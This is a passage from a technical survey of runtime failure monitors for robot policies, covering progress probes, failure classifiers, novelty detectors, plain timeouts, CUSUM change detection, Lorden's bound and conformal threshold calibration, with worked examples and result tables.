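Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, Progress Probes, avoids the slow external model by reading progress from the policy itself. They used $\pi_{0.5}$, the vision-language-action model that Crosby and colleagues also monitored. The method needs only recordings of successful runs and has four steps.

1. **Label the frames.** In a successful run of length $T$, the frame at time $t$ gets the label $\zeta_t = 1 - t/T$, the share of the run that remains. The label falls from 1 to 0, and no person has to assign it.
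2. **Fit a probe.** The policy processes each frame, and the monitor's designers record the activations $z_t$ at one layer of the network. Linear regression then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for which $\hat\zeta_t = w^\top z_t + b$ comes close to the label. Such a readout is a *linear probe*. This one has about 2,000 parameters.
3. **Subtract the schedule.** If successful runs last $\mu$ on average, a typical run has the share $1 - t/\mu$ left at time $t$. The score is the difference between the estimate and this schedule:

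$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right).$$

4. **Raise an alarm** if $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$. A positive score means that the attempt is behind schedule. A run that is ahead of schedule has a negative score and never triggers an alarm.

The label measures time rather than achievement. If the robot pauses for five seconds in a successful recording, the label falls during the pause just as it does while the robot works.

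Suppose the parcel policy needs 40 seconds on average to cross a hall, and $\delta$ is 0.2. The table compares the probe with a plain 48-second timeout, assuming that the probe reads the remaining share perfectly on healthy runs:

| Attempt | Estimated share remaining | Probe's alarm | Timeout's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, takes 36 s | falls steadily to 0 | none | none |
| Healthy but slow, takes 50 s | falls steadily to 0 | 40 s | 48 s |
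| Robot freezes at 10 s | stays at 0.75 | 18 s | 48 s |
| Parcel falls, robot drives on as usual | reaches 0 at 40 s and stays there | 48 s | 48 s |

When the robot freezes, the schedule keeps advancing, and the score passes $\delta$ after another $\delta\mu = 8$ seconds. In the last row, the activations do not reflect the loss of the parcel, so only the elapsed time shows that the attempt should have ended by now.

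The match with a 48-second timeout follows from the alarm rule. As long as the estimate stays between 0 and 1, the probe cannot raise an alarm before $\delta\mu$, or 8 seconds, and must raise one soon after $(1+\delta)\mu$, or 48 seconds. On a healthy run of length $T$, a perfect probe's score ends at $T/\mu - 1$, which exceeds $\delta$ only if $T$ is more than 48 seconds. The perfect probe therefore interrupts the same healthy attempts as the timeout, but earlier. Its advantage over the timeout is that it detects some stalls before 48 seconds.

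### What the probe caught

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful simulated runs of six tasks and tested it on 600 other runs, half of them failures. They measured performance by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When they took each run's highest score, the probe's AUROC was 0.909. It did almost as well on unfamiliar tasks, reaching 0.900 when they trained it on three of the tasks and tested it on the other three, across all 20 possible splits.

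The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per check on a workstation graphics card, because the policy has already computed the activations. A robot could run it at every step with negligible delay.

The AUROC of a whole run says nothing about when the alarm comes. With thresholds that allow 5% false alarms, the monitors had caught these shares of the failures at four points in the run:

| Monitor | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | End |
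|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, summed scores | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The percentages are measured from the start of the run, so some failures had probably not begun by the first checkpoint. Still, four out of five failures went undetected in the first half of the run, and more than a third were never detected. A fallback that needs time to work would often not have enough of it.

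The researchers tested the monitors on 120 runs of a real arm, with 10 successes and 10 failures on each of six tasks. They again marked the start of each failure by hand and measured how well each monitor separated failing frames from the rest. FAIL-Detect, in the last column, detects unfamiliar activations.

| Task | Probe | Probe, task not in training | Robometer, fine-tuned | FAIL-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
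| Stack blocks | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Put knife in bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Pick up upper spoon | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Move open candy bag | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Move open coffee bag | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Mean of the six | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

For three of these columns, the article's printed averages differ from the means of the task figures: it gives 0.78 for the probe, 0.75 for Robometer and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. The probe ranks first by the printed averages but below FAIL-Detect by the means of the task figures. It falls behind only because of the coffee-bean task. On the other five tasks, the probe averages 0.81 and FAIL-Detect averages 0.76.

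Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans occupy too few pixels to change the activations much, and that beans can spill even when the policy's actions are normal. That would explain a score near 0.5, but a score of 0.26 means that the probe usually rated failing frames as *less* behind schedule than healthy ones. This is possibly because a robot that pours beside the bowl still completes the pouring movement, so the frames look like those of a nearly finished task. That doesn't explain why the score rises to 0.84 when the researchers leave the task out of training. Both scores are weak evidence because there were only 20 runs per task.

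### Failure data, novelty and general reward models

A monitor can also learn to recognize failure instead of progress. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small classifier that reads the policy's last layer and outputs a failure score. It trains on whole runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment of failure. The idea came from a plot of one policy's activations, in which failing runs of different tasks drifted into the same region. One version gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, while the other uses a network with a memory of earlier steps.

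On simulated tasks absent from training, the two versions reached average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The classifier adds less than a millisecond per step. Its main drawback is that it needs failures for training, and these become harder to collect as the policy improves. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it 300 failures, and a policy that fails 2% of the time would need about 15,000 runs to produce that many. *SAFE* leaves out one simulated task because the policy succeeded in 98% of attempts, which left too few failures.

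Detectors of unfamiliar situations need no examples of failure, but they can raise false alarms when a situation is new but harmless. In the box-closing experiments by Agia and colleagues, detectors that compared camera images with earlier successful runs flagged every successful attempt when the boxes had unfamiliar sizes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues address this problem in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* with FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if two signals are high at the same time.

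One of FIPER's signals measures how unfamiliar the recent images are. A small network with fixed random weights turns the policy's encoding of each image into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict that list on successful runs. Large prediction errors indicate unfamiliar images. The other signal measures how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. FIPER samples many plans and computes their *entropy*, which is low if the plans fall into a few clear groups and high if they are scattered. Variance would not work here, because a policy that can confidently pass an obstacle on either side produces plans that are far apart, so their variance is high even though the policy is confident.

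Together, the two signals rule out harmless novelty that the policy handles confidently and brief uncertainty in a familiar scene. They probably also miss some stalls. For example, neither signal rises when a policy confidently carries out a familiar but wrong task.

By contrast, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) needs no recordings of the monitored policy. It is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Given an instruction and a video, it estimates progress frame by frame. For successful recordings the target is $t/T$, which runs in the opposite direction to the progress probe's label. Failed recordings have no such label, so the model also learns to predict which of two videos shows the task done better. Some of these pairs contain a video played backwards, to imitate a robot undoing its work. In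 others, one video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, and its progress target is zero.

Those comparisons mattered more for failures than the progress labels did. With progress labels alone, the model's estimates on new successful videos already correlated with time at 0.93, but its ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts agreed with the true order at only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding comparisons raised this agreement to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. The correlation on successful videos barely changed, so a high correlation there does not show that a model can recognize failure.

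Liang and colleagues also tested failure detection on seven tasks without further training. They measured it by the F1 score, which is high only if most alarms are correct and most failures trigger an alarm. Robometer averaged 0.81, ranging from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana, while GPT-5 mini averaged 0.33.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran all these methods on their simulated tasks. They tested FIPER's two signals separately, so the table doesn't show how well the rule that combines them works.

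| Monitor | Recordings of the policy's tasks it needs | Time per check | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | successes | 0.026 ms | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SAFE, summed scores | successes and failures | 0.12 ms | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| FIPER, unfamiliar images | successes | 0.25 ms | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FIPER, uncertain actions | successes | 1.1 ms | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Sentinel's action test | successes | 0.4 ms | 0.48 | 0.48 |
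| Robometer | successes, for the schedule | 550 ms | 0.78 | – |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | successes and failures | 550 ms | 0.92 | – |

The novelty signal performs much worse on unseen tasks, where everything is unfamiliar. Sentinel's action test did well on the policies it was designed for but is no better than chance here. Sampling extra plans also slows the policy. *SAFE* reports that sampling ten plans instead of one made two policies 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

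### What a plain timer would score

Failed runs often continue to the time limit, so a monitor that uses only elapsed time can separate them from successful ones. This complicates all of these results, as it did the liveness monitor's 94%.

For the door policy, a 28-second timeout catches every stuck attempt and interrupts 5.2% of healthy ones. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, is 97.4%. A 44-second timeout scores higher, at 99.5%, even though it leaves a stuck robot scraping at the door for another 16 seconds.

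Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, worked out how far this effect can go. Let $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ be the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by time $\tau$. No monitor that uses only the clock can exceed a balanced accuracy of

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(1 + \max_\tau\,[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)]\Bigr),$$

and a timeout at the best $\tau$ reaches it. The calculation needs only the lengths of the runs. In 21 of 25 published sets of robot runs, the limit was at least 0.76.

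They then replaced FIPER's score with a step counter and kept the rest of its procedure, including how it sets thresholds. The last column of the table compares only runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length. These runs have all lasted equally long at that point, so the step counter scores exactly 0.5.

| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER, runs still going at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
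| Stacking | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| PushT | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Pretzel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Push Chair | 0.97 | 1.00 | too few runs |

On PushT, every failed run lasted to the 38-step limit. FIPER caught 98% of these failures but also flagged 56% of the successes, while the clock caught all the failures and flagged only 6% of the successes. On Stacking, the clock failed because the calibration runs produced a poor threshold. Given the run lengths on that task, a clock could have reached 0.99.

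Sentinel's results have the same problem. If the distance between successive plans never changed, its running sum would only measure elapsed time. Li and colleagues found that elapsed time alone, under Sentinel's alarm rule, scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on the published runs. On the 20 real attempts to push a chair, elapsed time scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.95, a difference well within chance.

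Li and colleagues isolated the cause by recording 816 new simulated runs of one policy and scoring the clock under two rules for ending a run. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every run continued for the same number of steps and 0.965 when successful runs stopped at success.

A timer can still be a good monitor, since any robot can measure elapsed time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, whose step counter separated failures from successes perfectly, found that a plain timer can also add less overhead than a more complex monitor. Stopping every attempt at step 168 added almost no overhead compared with never intervening, while their monitor of the time since the arm last moved added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task. An engineer who installs a more complex monitor needs to know what information it provides beyond elapsed time.

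One possible gain over a clock is an earlier alarm. Li and colleagues also used a measure that gives less credit for late detection. On that measure, the clock never significantly beat FIPER, and FIPER was clearly ahead on Stacking and Pretzel. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage. Its monitor breaks a policy's activations into features with readable names, such as "gripper closing next", and learns from successful and failed runs how these features behave before a failure. It raised the alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, compared with 49 to 158 steps for a timer set to the length that 95% of successful runs stay under.

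Ahmed and colleagues date the start of a failure to the moment by which a set share of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reaches, or to an object's last fall if that comes earlier. This definition depends partly on time, but the comparison is still fair to the timer because the monitor's and the timer's delays are measured from the same point. On two other tasks, they scored only the opening frames, where run length gives an AUROC of 0.50. Their monitor reached 0.72 on ringing a bell, where failures show early, but only 0.58 on lifting a pot, where most failures came later.

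Some evidence also suggests that failure classifiers detect more than elapsed time. Li and colleagues did not rerun the trained classifiers from *SAFE*, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built two similar ones. Both beat chance in all three tests, even when only the early part of each run was scored. The arm-movement monitor did so in one of four tests.

A monitor can also score well partly because some tasks fail more often than others. On 500 runs of ten tasks published with *SAFE*, a predictor based only on how often other runs of the same task had failed reached an AUROC of 0.84. Bhardwaj and colleagues used equal numbers of successes and failures, which should remove most of this advantage.

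The way failures are labelled can also make elapsed time a good predictor of failure. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe to recognise the last steps before a failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.972 within failed runs. If no drop, wrong object or stall occurred, they took the timeout as the moment of failure. In those runs, the steps to be recognised were the last ones before the time limit, which elapsed time alone can identify. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their probe may have learned a feature of task progress. With a threshold set on undisturbed runs, it also raised 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run.

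Bhardwaj and colleagues do not compare their probe with a plain timer, and Li and colleagues did not audit it, so we can only infer how much of its 0.909 comes from elapsed time. The probe's score includes $t/\mu$, which grows at the same rate on every run of a task, so the probe must benefit if failed runs last longer. The frame-by-frame figures have a similar bias, because every frame after a failure starts counts as failing, and those frames come late in the run.

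Two of their other results suggest that elapsed time does not fully explain the monitor's performance. When they kept the same schedule but changed the network that supplied the activations, the AUROC was 0.93 with $\pi_{0.5}$, 0.88 with PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which $\pi_{0.5}$ is built, and 0.61 with the original Robometer. If run length alone separated the outcomes, changing the network should not have made so much difference. The probe also caught 64% of failures by the end of the run. If every failed run had outlasted 95% of the successful ones, a timer with the same false-alarm rate would have caught them all. So either many failed runs ended early, or the activations made the monitor worse than a timer at that threshold. Replacing $\hat\zeta_t$ with a constant would turn the score into a plain timer, and rescoring the same 600 runs that way would show how much the activations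 contribute.

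## Detection delay against false alarms

Whether a monitor counts seconds, tracks a bettor's wealth or reads a network's activations, someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. Researchers often say that their threshold "controls" false alarms, but they can mean three different things.

### Per attempt, ever, or per unit of time

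For a subtask with a clear start and end, the usual guarantee is that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of healthy attempts will trigger an alarm. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a robot that makes 200 healthy attempts a day will have at most 10 false alarms a day on average.

Betting monitors give a stronger guarantee, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that a healthy run *ever* triggers an alarm, however long it lasts. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the inequality to functions that bound the probability of entering an unsafe state. Their monitor resets its wealth at the start of each episode, so 200 healthy episodes at a level of 5% can again produce 10 false alarms. If the engineer knows how long an episode can last, the alarm boundary can also vary over time. Raising it early in the episode preserves the 5% level,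 while lowering it early speeds up detection but pushes the bound on the false-alarm probability above 5%.

For a system that runs all day, engineers usually limit the rate of false alarms. They require

$$E[\text{steps until the first alarm} \mid \text{the system stays healthy}] \ge \gamma,$$

which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) calls the average run length to false alarm. This accepts that a false alarm will come eventually and limits only how often.

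A guarantee that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits continuous operation poorly. Suppose a monitor detects every stall within about 100 steps, whenever it begins. In an endless run, a healthy robot is certain to eventually produce 100 steps that look like a stall by chance, and the monitor will raise a false alarm. To keep the guarantee forever, a monitor must react more and more slowly to stalls that begin later in the run. The guarantee is better suited to a run of unknown but limited length in which one false alarm would be very expensive, for example because it takes the robot out of service.

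The chance of a false alarm depends on how long the monitored obligation lasts as well as on the false-alarm rate per step. If false alarms occur at a roughly constant rate averaging one per 1,000 steps, a healthy attempt of 30 steps has about a 3% chance of triggering one, and a healthy journey of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes the same point about monitors that watch a language model's output for the start of a made-up passage. Its texts are about 120 tokens (word fragments) long, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per text requires a rate of roughly 0.01% per token.

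### A stall that could begin at any step

Suppose a monitor receives the progress $x_t$ made at each step. While the policy is healthy, these increments are independent and normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. During a stall, the mean is 0. A single increment is weak evidence of whether the policy has stalled, because even a healthy policy goes backwards in 31% of steps.

The monitor can measure how much better a stall explains an increment than healthy progress does. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the healthy and stalled probability densities, the evidence from one step is

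$$Z_t = \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)} = \frac{0.25 - x_t}{2}.$$

If the monitor knew when a stall would have begun, it could add up the evidence from that step onwards. It doesn't know, so it considers every possible starting point and keeps the largest sum, or zero if all the sums are negative. This doesn't require storing the whole log. Once the running sum falls below zero, the steps so far can only weaken the case for a stall, so the monitor drops them:

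$$W_n = \max(0,\ W_{n-1} + Z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

It raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $a$. Page proposed this rule, known as *CUSUM* (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give the derivation. In this short example, the stall begins at step 4:

| Step | Policy | $x_t$ | $Z_t$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | 0.9 | −0.325 | 0 |
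| 2 | healthy | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 3 | healthy | 0.7 | −0.225 | 0 |
| 4 | stalled | −0.4 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 5 | stalled | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.200 |
| 6 | stalled | −0.9 | 0.575 | 0.775 |

An inactivity timer that counted the increment at step 5 as progress would reset to zero, whereas the increment only partly reduces the evidence accumulated in the CUSUM statistic.

CUSUM also resembles a betting monitor. The quantity $e^{W_n}$ is the wealth of a bettor whose wealth is topped up to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Ville's inequality no longer applies with these top-ups, so a false alarm will eventually occur. In return, the monitor has at least 1 to bet when a stall begins, even after a long healthy period.

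### Lorden's bound

In 1971, Lorden proved a limit on how fast any rule can be. Let $I$ be the average of $Z_t$ during a stall, which is the information per step. As the required mean time between false alarms $\gamma$ grows, no rule can have a worst-case average delay much below

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{I}.$$

"Worst-case" means the worst case over all times when the stall could begin and all possible histories before it. CUSUM with the threshold $a = \log\gamma$ guarantees a mean time of at least $\gamma$ between false alarms. During a stall, $W_n$ rises by $I$ per step on average, so it takes about $(\log\gamma)/I$ steps to reach the threshold.

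For normally distributed increments, $I$ is the squared difference between the two means divided by twice the variance, here $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$. The last column below comes from a standard approximation for CUSUM with the threshold set to produce exactly the required rate of false alarms:

| False alarms | Standard deviation | $\log\gamma/I$ | Delay of tuned CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| one per 1,000 steps | 1 | 55 steps | 31 steps |
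| one per 10,000 steps | 1 | 74 steps | 49 steps |
| one per 1,000 steps | 0.5 | 14 steps | 10 steps |

The theorem describes the limit of very large $\gamma$, so the tuned rule doesn't contradict it. The threshold $\log 1000 = 6.9$ is higher than necessary for one false alarm per 1,000 steps. It produces only about one per 14,000, and a threshold of 4.3 is enough. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that Moustakides later proved CUSUM exactly optimal by Lorden's measure when its threshold is tuned this way, so 31 steps is the true minimum for the first row.

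The formula predicts the *change* in delay well. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 18 or 19 steps of delay in either column. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) states that, in general, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Halving the noise quadruples the information per step and cuts the delay by about two thirds. If a door must open within 30 seconds and each step takes one second, a delay of 31 steps is too long, and the engineer needs a better progress signal more than a better threshold.

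### Correlated steps and unfamiliar stalls

A robot's increments are rarely independent. If someone walks slowly in front of it, for example, it makes several small increments in a row. If the correlation between neighbouring increments is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the variance of long sums is three times what it would be with independent increments. By a rough calculation, a threshold that gave one false alarm per 1,000 independent steps then gives more than one per 100.

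An engineer who knows the correlation can build it into $Z_t$, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe an extension of Lorden's bound to dependent data. But the information per step falls to a third, so the first-order delay rises from 55 to 166 steps. Such corrections can also overestimate the delay, as they did tenfold in Itkin's experiments, because detection came before the correlations had time to average out.

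CUSUM also needs to know what a stall looks like. With the threshold of 4.3 designed for stalls of mean 0, other behaviour leads to these average times to an alarm:

| What the policy does | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|
| slides back by 0.5 per step on average | 12 |
| makes no progress on average, as assumed | 31 |
| stands perfectly still ($x_t = 0$ every time) | 35 |
| creeps forward by 0.2 per step on average | 70 |
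| creeps forward by 0.3 per step on average | 135 |

A healthy policy would almost never produce exactly zero, so a monitor designed to detect perfect stillness could raise the alarm at the first zero. This CUSUM instead treats each zero as weak evidence.

Lorden's solution searches over both the unknown mean and the unknown starting point. This achieves the same first-order delay as knowing the mean in advance for a broad family of distributions. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) instead estimates the new behaviour from recent observations while the monitor runs.

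*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) shows that when healthy behaviour is also uncertain, the relevant information is the distance from the stall to the most similar healthy behaviour. If healthy policies can average anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 per step, the information falls from 0.125 to 0.045, and the first-order delay rises from 55 to about 150 steps.

With a learned score, the formula still applies approximately, but $I$ becomes the information that the score uses. Itkin estimated that his 33 features contained enough information to detect a made-up passage in 1.3 tokens, at one false alarm per 100 tokens. His learned score used less than a quarter of that information. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught fewer than one in three passages, and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect those. When he included the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

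Robotics studies commonly average detection delay over only the failures that the detector caught. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can achieve a short detection time by raising very few alarms or by flagging every run immediately.

The measured delay also depends on when the stall is taken to begin. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) dates a failure to an obvious mistake or to the moment when progress has stalled badly enough to require intervention. If a person sees that need only 6 seconds after the gripper has slipped for good, the delay measured from that moment is 6 seconds shorter than the delay measured from the slip.

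### Thresholds from successful runs

Engineers usually know neither the healthy nor the stalled distribution, but they can record successful runs. *Conformal calibration* turns these into a threshold with a per-attempt promise:

1. Record $M$ successful runs that played no part in training the score.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these maxima and use the $r$-th smallest as the threshold, with $r = \lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

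If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that it lands above the threshold is $(M+1-r)/(M+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and it allows steps within a run to be correlated because each run contributes only one number.

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) combines this with CUSUM. Its policies turn random noise into an action plan in several small stages. The score measures how much the path from noise to plan bends, and the path tends to bend more when the policy is more uncertain. The monitor subtracts the healthy average and a small allowance from each score and adds the result to a running total. To set the CUSUM threshold for $\alpha = 0.1$ in simulation, the researchers took the 46th smallest of 50 peaks.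 The theory then allows false alarms in 5 out of 51 healthy runs, or 9.8%, and the median rate across all the simulated comparisons was 9.7%.

The monitor caught between 40% and 94% of failures, depending on the setting, across eight simulated settings and one real robot. It missed a failure in which the policy confidently turned on the wrong burner. Many of its false alarms came from real but temporary stalls, such as repeated attempts to grasp a fallen object.

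With $M$ successful calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate $\alpha$ that can be guaranteed is $1/(M+1)$, so a 10% guarantee takes at least 9 runs, 5% takes 19 and 1% takes 99. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 runs for a 5% level, so its threshold is the highest score in any of them. The real robot in the flow-matching experiment had only 8 calibration runs, one too few for its 10% target.

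The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that an engineer might have recorded. With 19 runs and the maximum as the threshold, there is a 13.5% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. The guarantee does not cover detection either. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5% of attempts, regardless of what the robot did, would satisfy a 5% guarantee.

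### Time-varying bands in FAIL-Detect

A constant threshold has to be above the highest scores of healthy runs. If a policy's score normally peaks when the gripper touches the handle, the threshold must be above that peak, and a smaller but suspicious rise during the approach, when scores are normally low, goes unnoticed. FAIL-Detect, the system Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore uses a threshold that changes during the run.

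It divides the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a scale $s_t$, which can be constant or can follow how widely the typical runs spread at that time. For each run $j$ in the second group, the method finds the largest scaled excess over the average,

$$D_j = \max_t \frac{\text{score}_j(t) - \mu_t}{s_t}.$$

(The paper's appendix prints the difference in reverse, which would measure drops below the average.) The threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t + h\,s_t$, where $h$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these values. The groups must be separate so that the same runs don't determine both the band's shape and its width.

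Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, with $\alpha = 0.05$. In simulation, 224 to 296 successful runs per task from one type of policy were used for the average, and 523 to 693 for the width. With the best score chosen for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because an engineer would have to choose the score in advance.

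The real robot supplied far fewer runs. In five of its eight settings, only 12 to 18 runs determined the width, which is too few to guarantee a 5% level. With 12 runs, the lowest level that can be guaranteed is 1 in 13, or 7.7%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which builds its band the same way, describes its level as approximate because it uses the quantile without correcting for the finite number of runs.

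To isolate the band's effect, Xu and colleagues applied it to Sentinel's action test. With the usual constant threshold, a failing run triggers an alarm only after its sum exceeds the final value of a typical success. The table gives average detection times in simulation steps, measured from the start of the run. When most runs succeed, the weighted accuracy in the last two columns depends mostly on the share of failures caught.

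| Task | Typical successful run | Detection, constant | Detection, varying | Accuracy, constant | Accuracy, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut on peg | 151 | 352 | 119 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Handing over a hammer | 469 | 655 | 313 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Assembling a tool frame | 480 | 662 | 295 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Can into bin | 116 | 384 | 306 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

On the first three tasks, the constant threshold raised alarms long after a successful run would have ended. On the can task, the varying band also raised alarms too late and caught fewer failures.

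Other comparisons disagree about whether a varying or constant threshold is better. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found little difference for one policy, but for another, a varying band was noticeably better than a constant conformal threshold or a fixed value of 0.5. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* argues that varying bands break down on long runs and uses a constant threshold. One likely reason for the breakdown is that few successful runs last long enough to determine the late part of the band.

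Trying both kinds and keeping the better one biases the results if the engineer compares them on the test runs. Li and colleagues found that FIPER's published procedure does this. When they chose the settings on half of the runs and scored them on the other half, a measure that rewards early detection fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on the pretzel task.

### When the calibration no longer applies

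The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the joint probability of the calibration runs and the new run does not depend on their order. Someone given the shuffled recordings could therefore only guess which run came last.

Reusing training data can break this condition. Ahmed and colleagues raise an alarm after three consecutive frames above a threshold. They set the threshold so that 5% of the successful runs used to fit the monitor trigger an alarm. New successful runs may well trigger alarms more often, because the monitor was not fitted to them.

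A changed environment also breaks it. In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 centimetres mid-run, and the old bands still worked well. But on the real robot, they started one task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula, and another with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With the old bands, most scores flagged more of the successful runs, in some cases nearly all of them. The policy could still finish, but its movements were often slow or jerky and its scores were higher.

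New bands solved part of the problem, but they required successful runs in the new environment. The band for the crumpled towel used 17 successful runs, which take around 29 attempts to collect at that policy's success rate of about 58%.

Updating the policy has the same effect as changing the environment, because a new network produces different activations and movements even in front of the same door. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies failure detection under changed conditions, but keeps the policy fixed from the detector's training through its evaluation.

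In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real robot arms, changing the task and the policy version at the same time. The average AUROC of a monitor trained before the change fell from 0.62 to 0.54, close to chance. A new threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change which runs score higher than others.

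Their own monitor refits the last layer of its network to the outcome after each run, which raised the AUROC after the switch to 0.66. Before the switch, when nothing had changed yet, refitting lowered the AUROC to 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the fixed monitor.

The alarm threshold $\tau$ adapts separately, and only after successful runs:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[\text{alarm}] - \alpha\bigr),$$

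where $\mathbf{1}[\text{alarm}]$ is 1 if the run triggered an alarm and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. The moves cancel out when one success in ten triggers an alarm. This works without exchangeability, but the guarantee is weak at first. After $N$ successes, the observed false-alarm rate lies within $21/N$ of the target, so the margin is 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes and a useless 21 points after 100.

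In simulation, the false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9% across the test suites, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed at the same time. Updating the threshold after failures as well as successes would be a mistake, because failures usually trigger alarms, and the threshold would keep rising until many of them no longer did. On one suite, the version that updated after both caught 29% of failures, compared with 94% for the version that learned from successes alone.

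Like other adaptive thresholds, this one can't learn from attempts that an alarm has cut short.

### Choosing a timeout by cost

None of these guarantees determines whether $\alpha$ should be 1% or 10%. That depends on what errors cost. Take the door policy again, with 5% of attempts stuck from the start and the rest finishing with probability 0.1 per second. Suppose that aborting a healthy attempt costs 60 units and each second of a stuck attempt costs 1. With a timeout of $T$ seconds, the expected cost per attempt is

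$$60 \times 0.95 \times 0.9^T \;+\; 0.05\,T.$$

The cost of aborting a stuck attempt is the same for every timeout, so it doesn't affect the choice.

| Timeout | False aborts | Stalled time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 6.9 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| 28 s | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 44 s | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 66 s | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The minimum is at about 45 seconds. If the attempt is healthy, it has a 0.1 chance of finishing in the next second, so waiting that second avoids a false abort often enough to save $0.1 \times 60 = 6$ units on average. If the attempt is stuck, waiting loses 1 unit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the odds that the attempt is stuck reach 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

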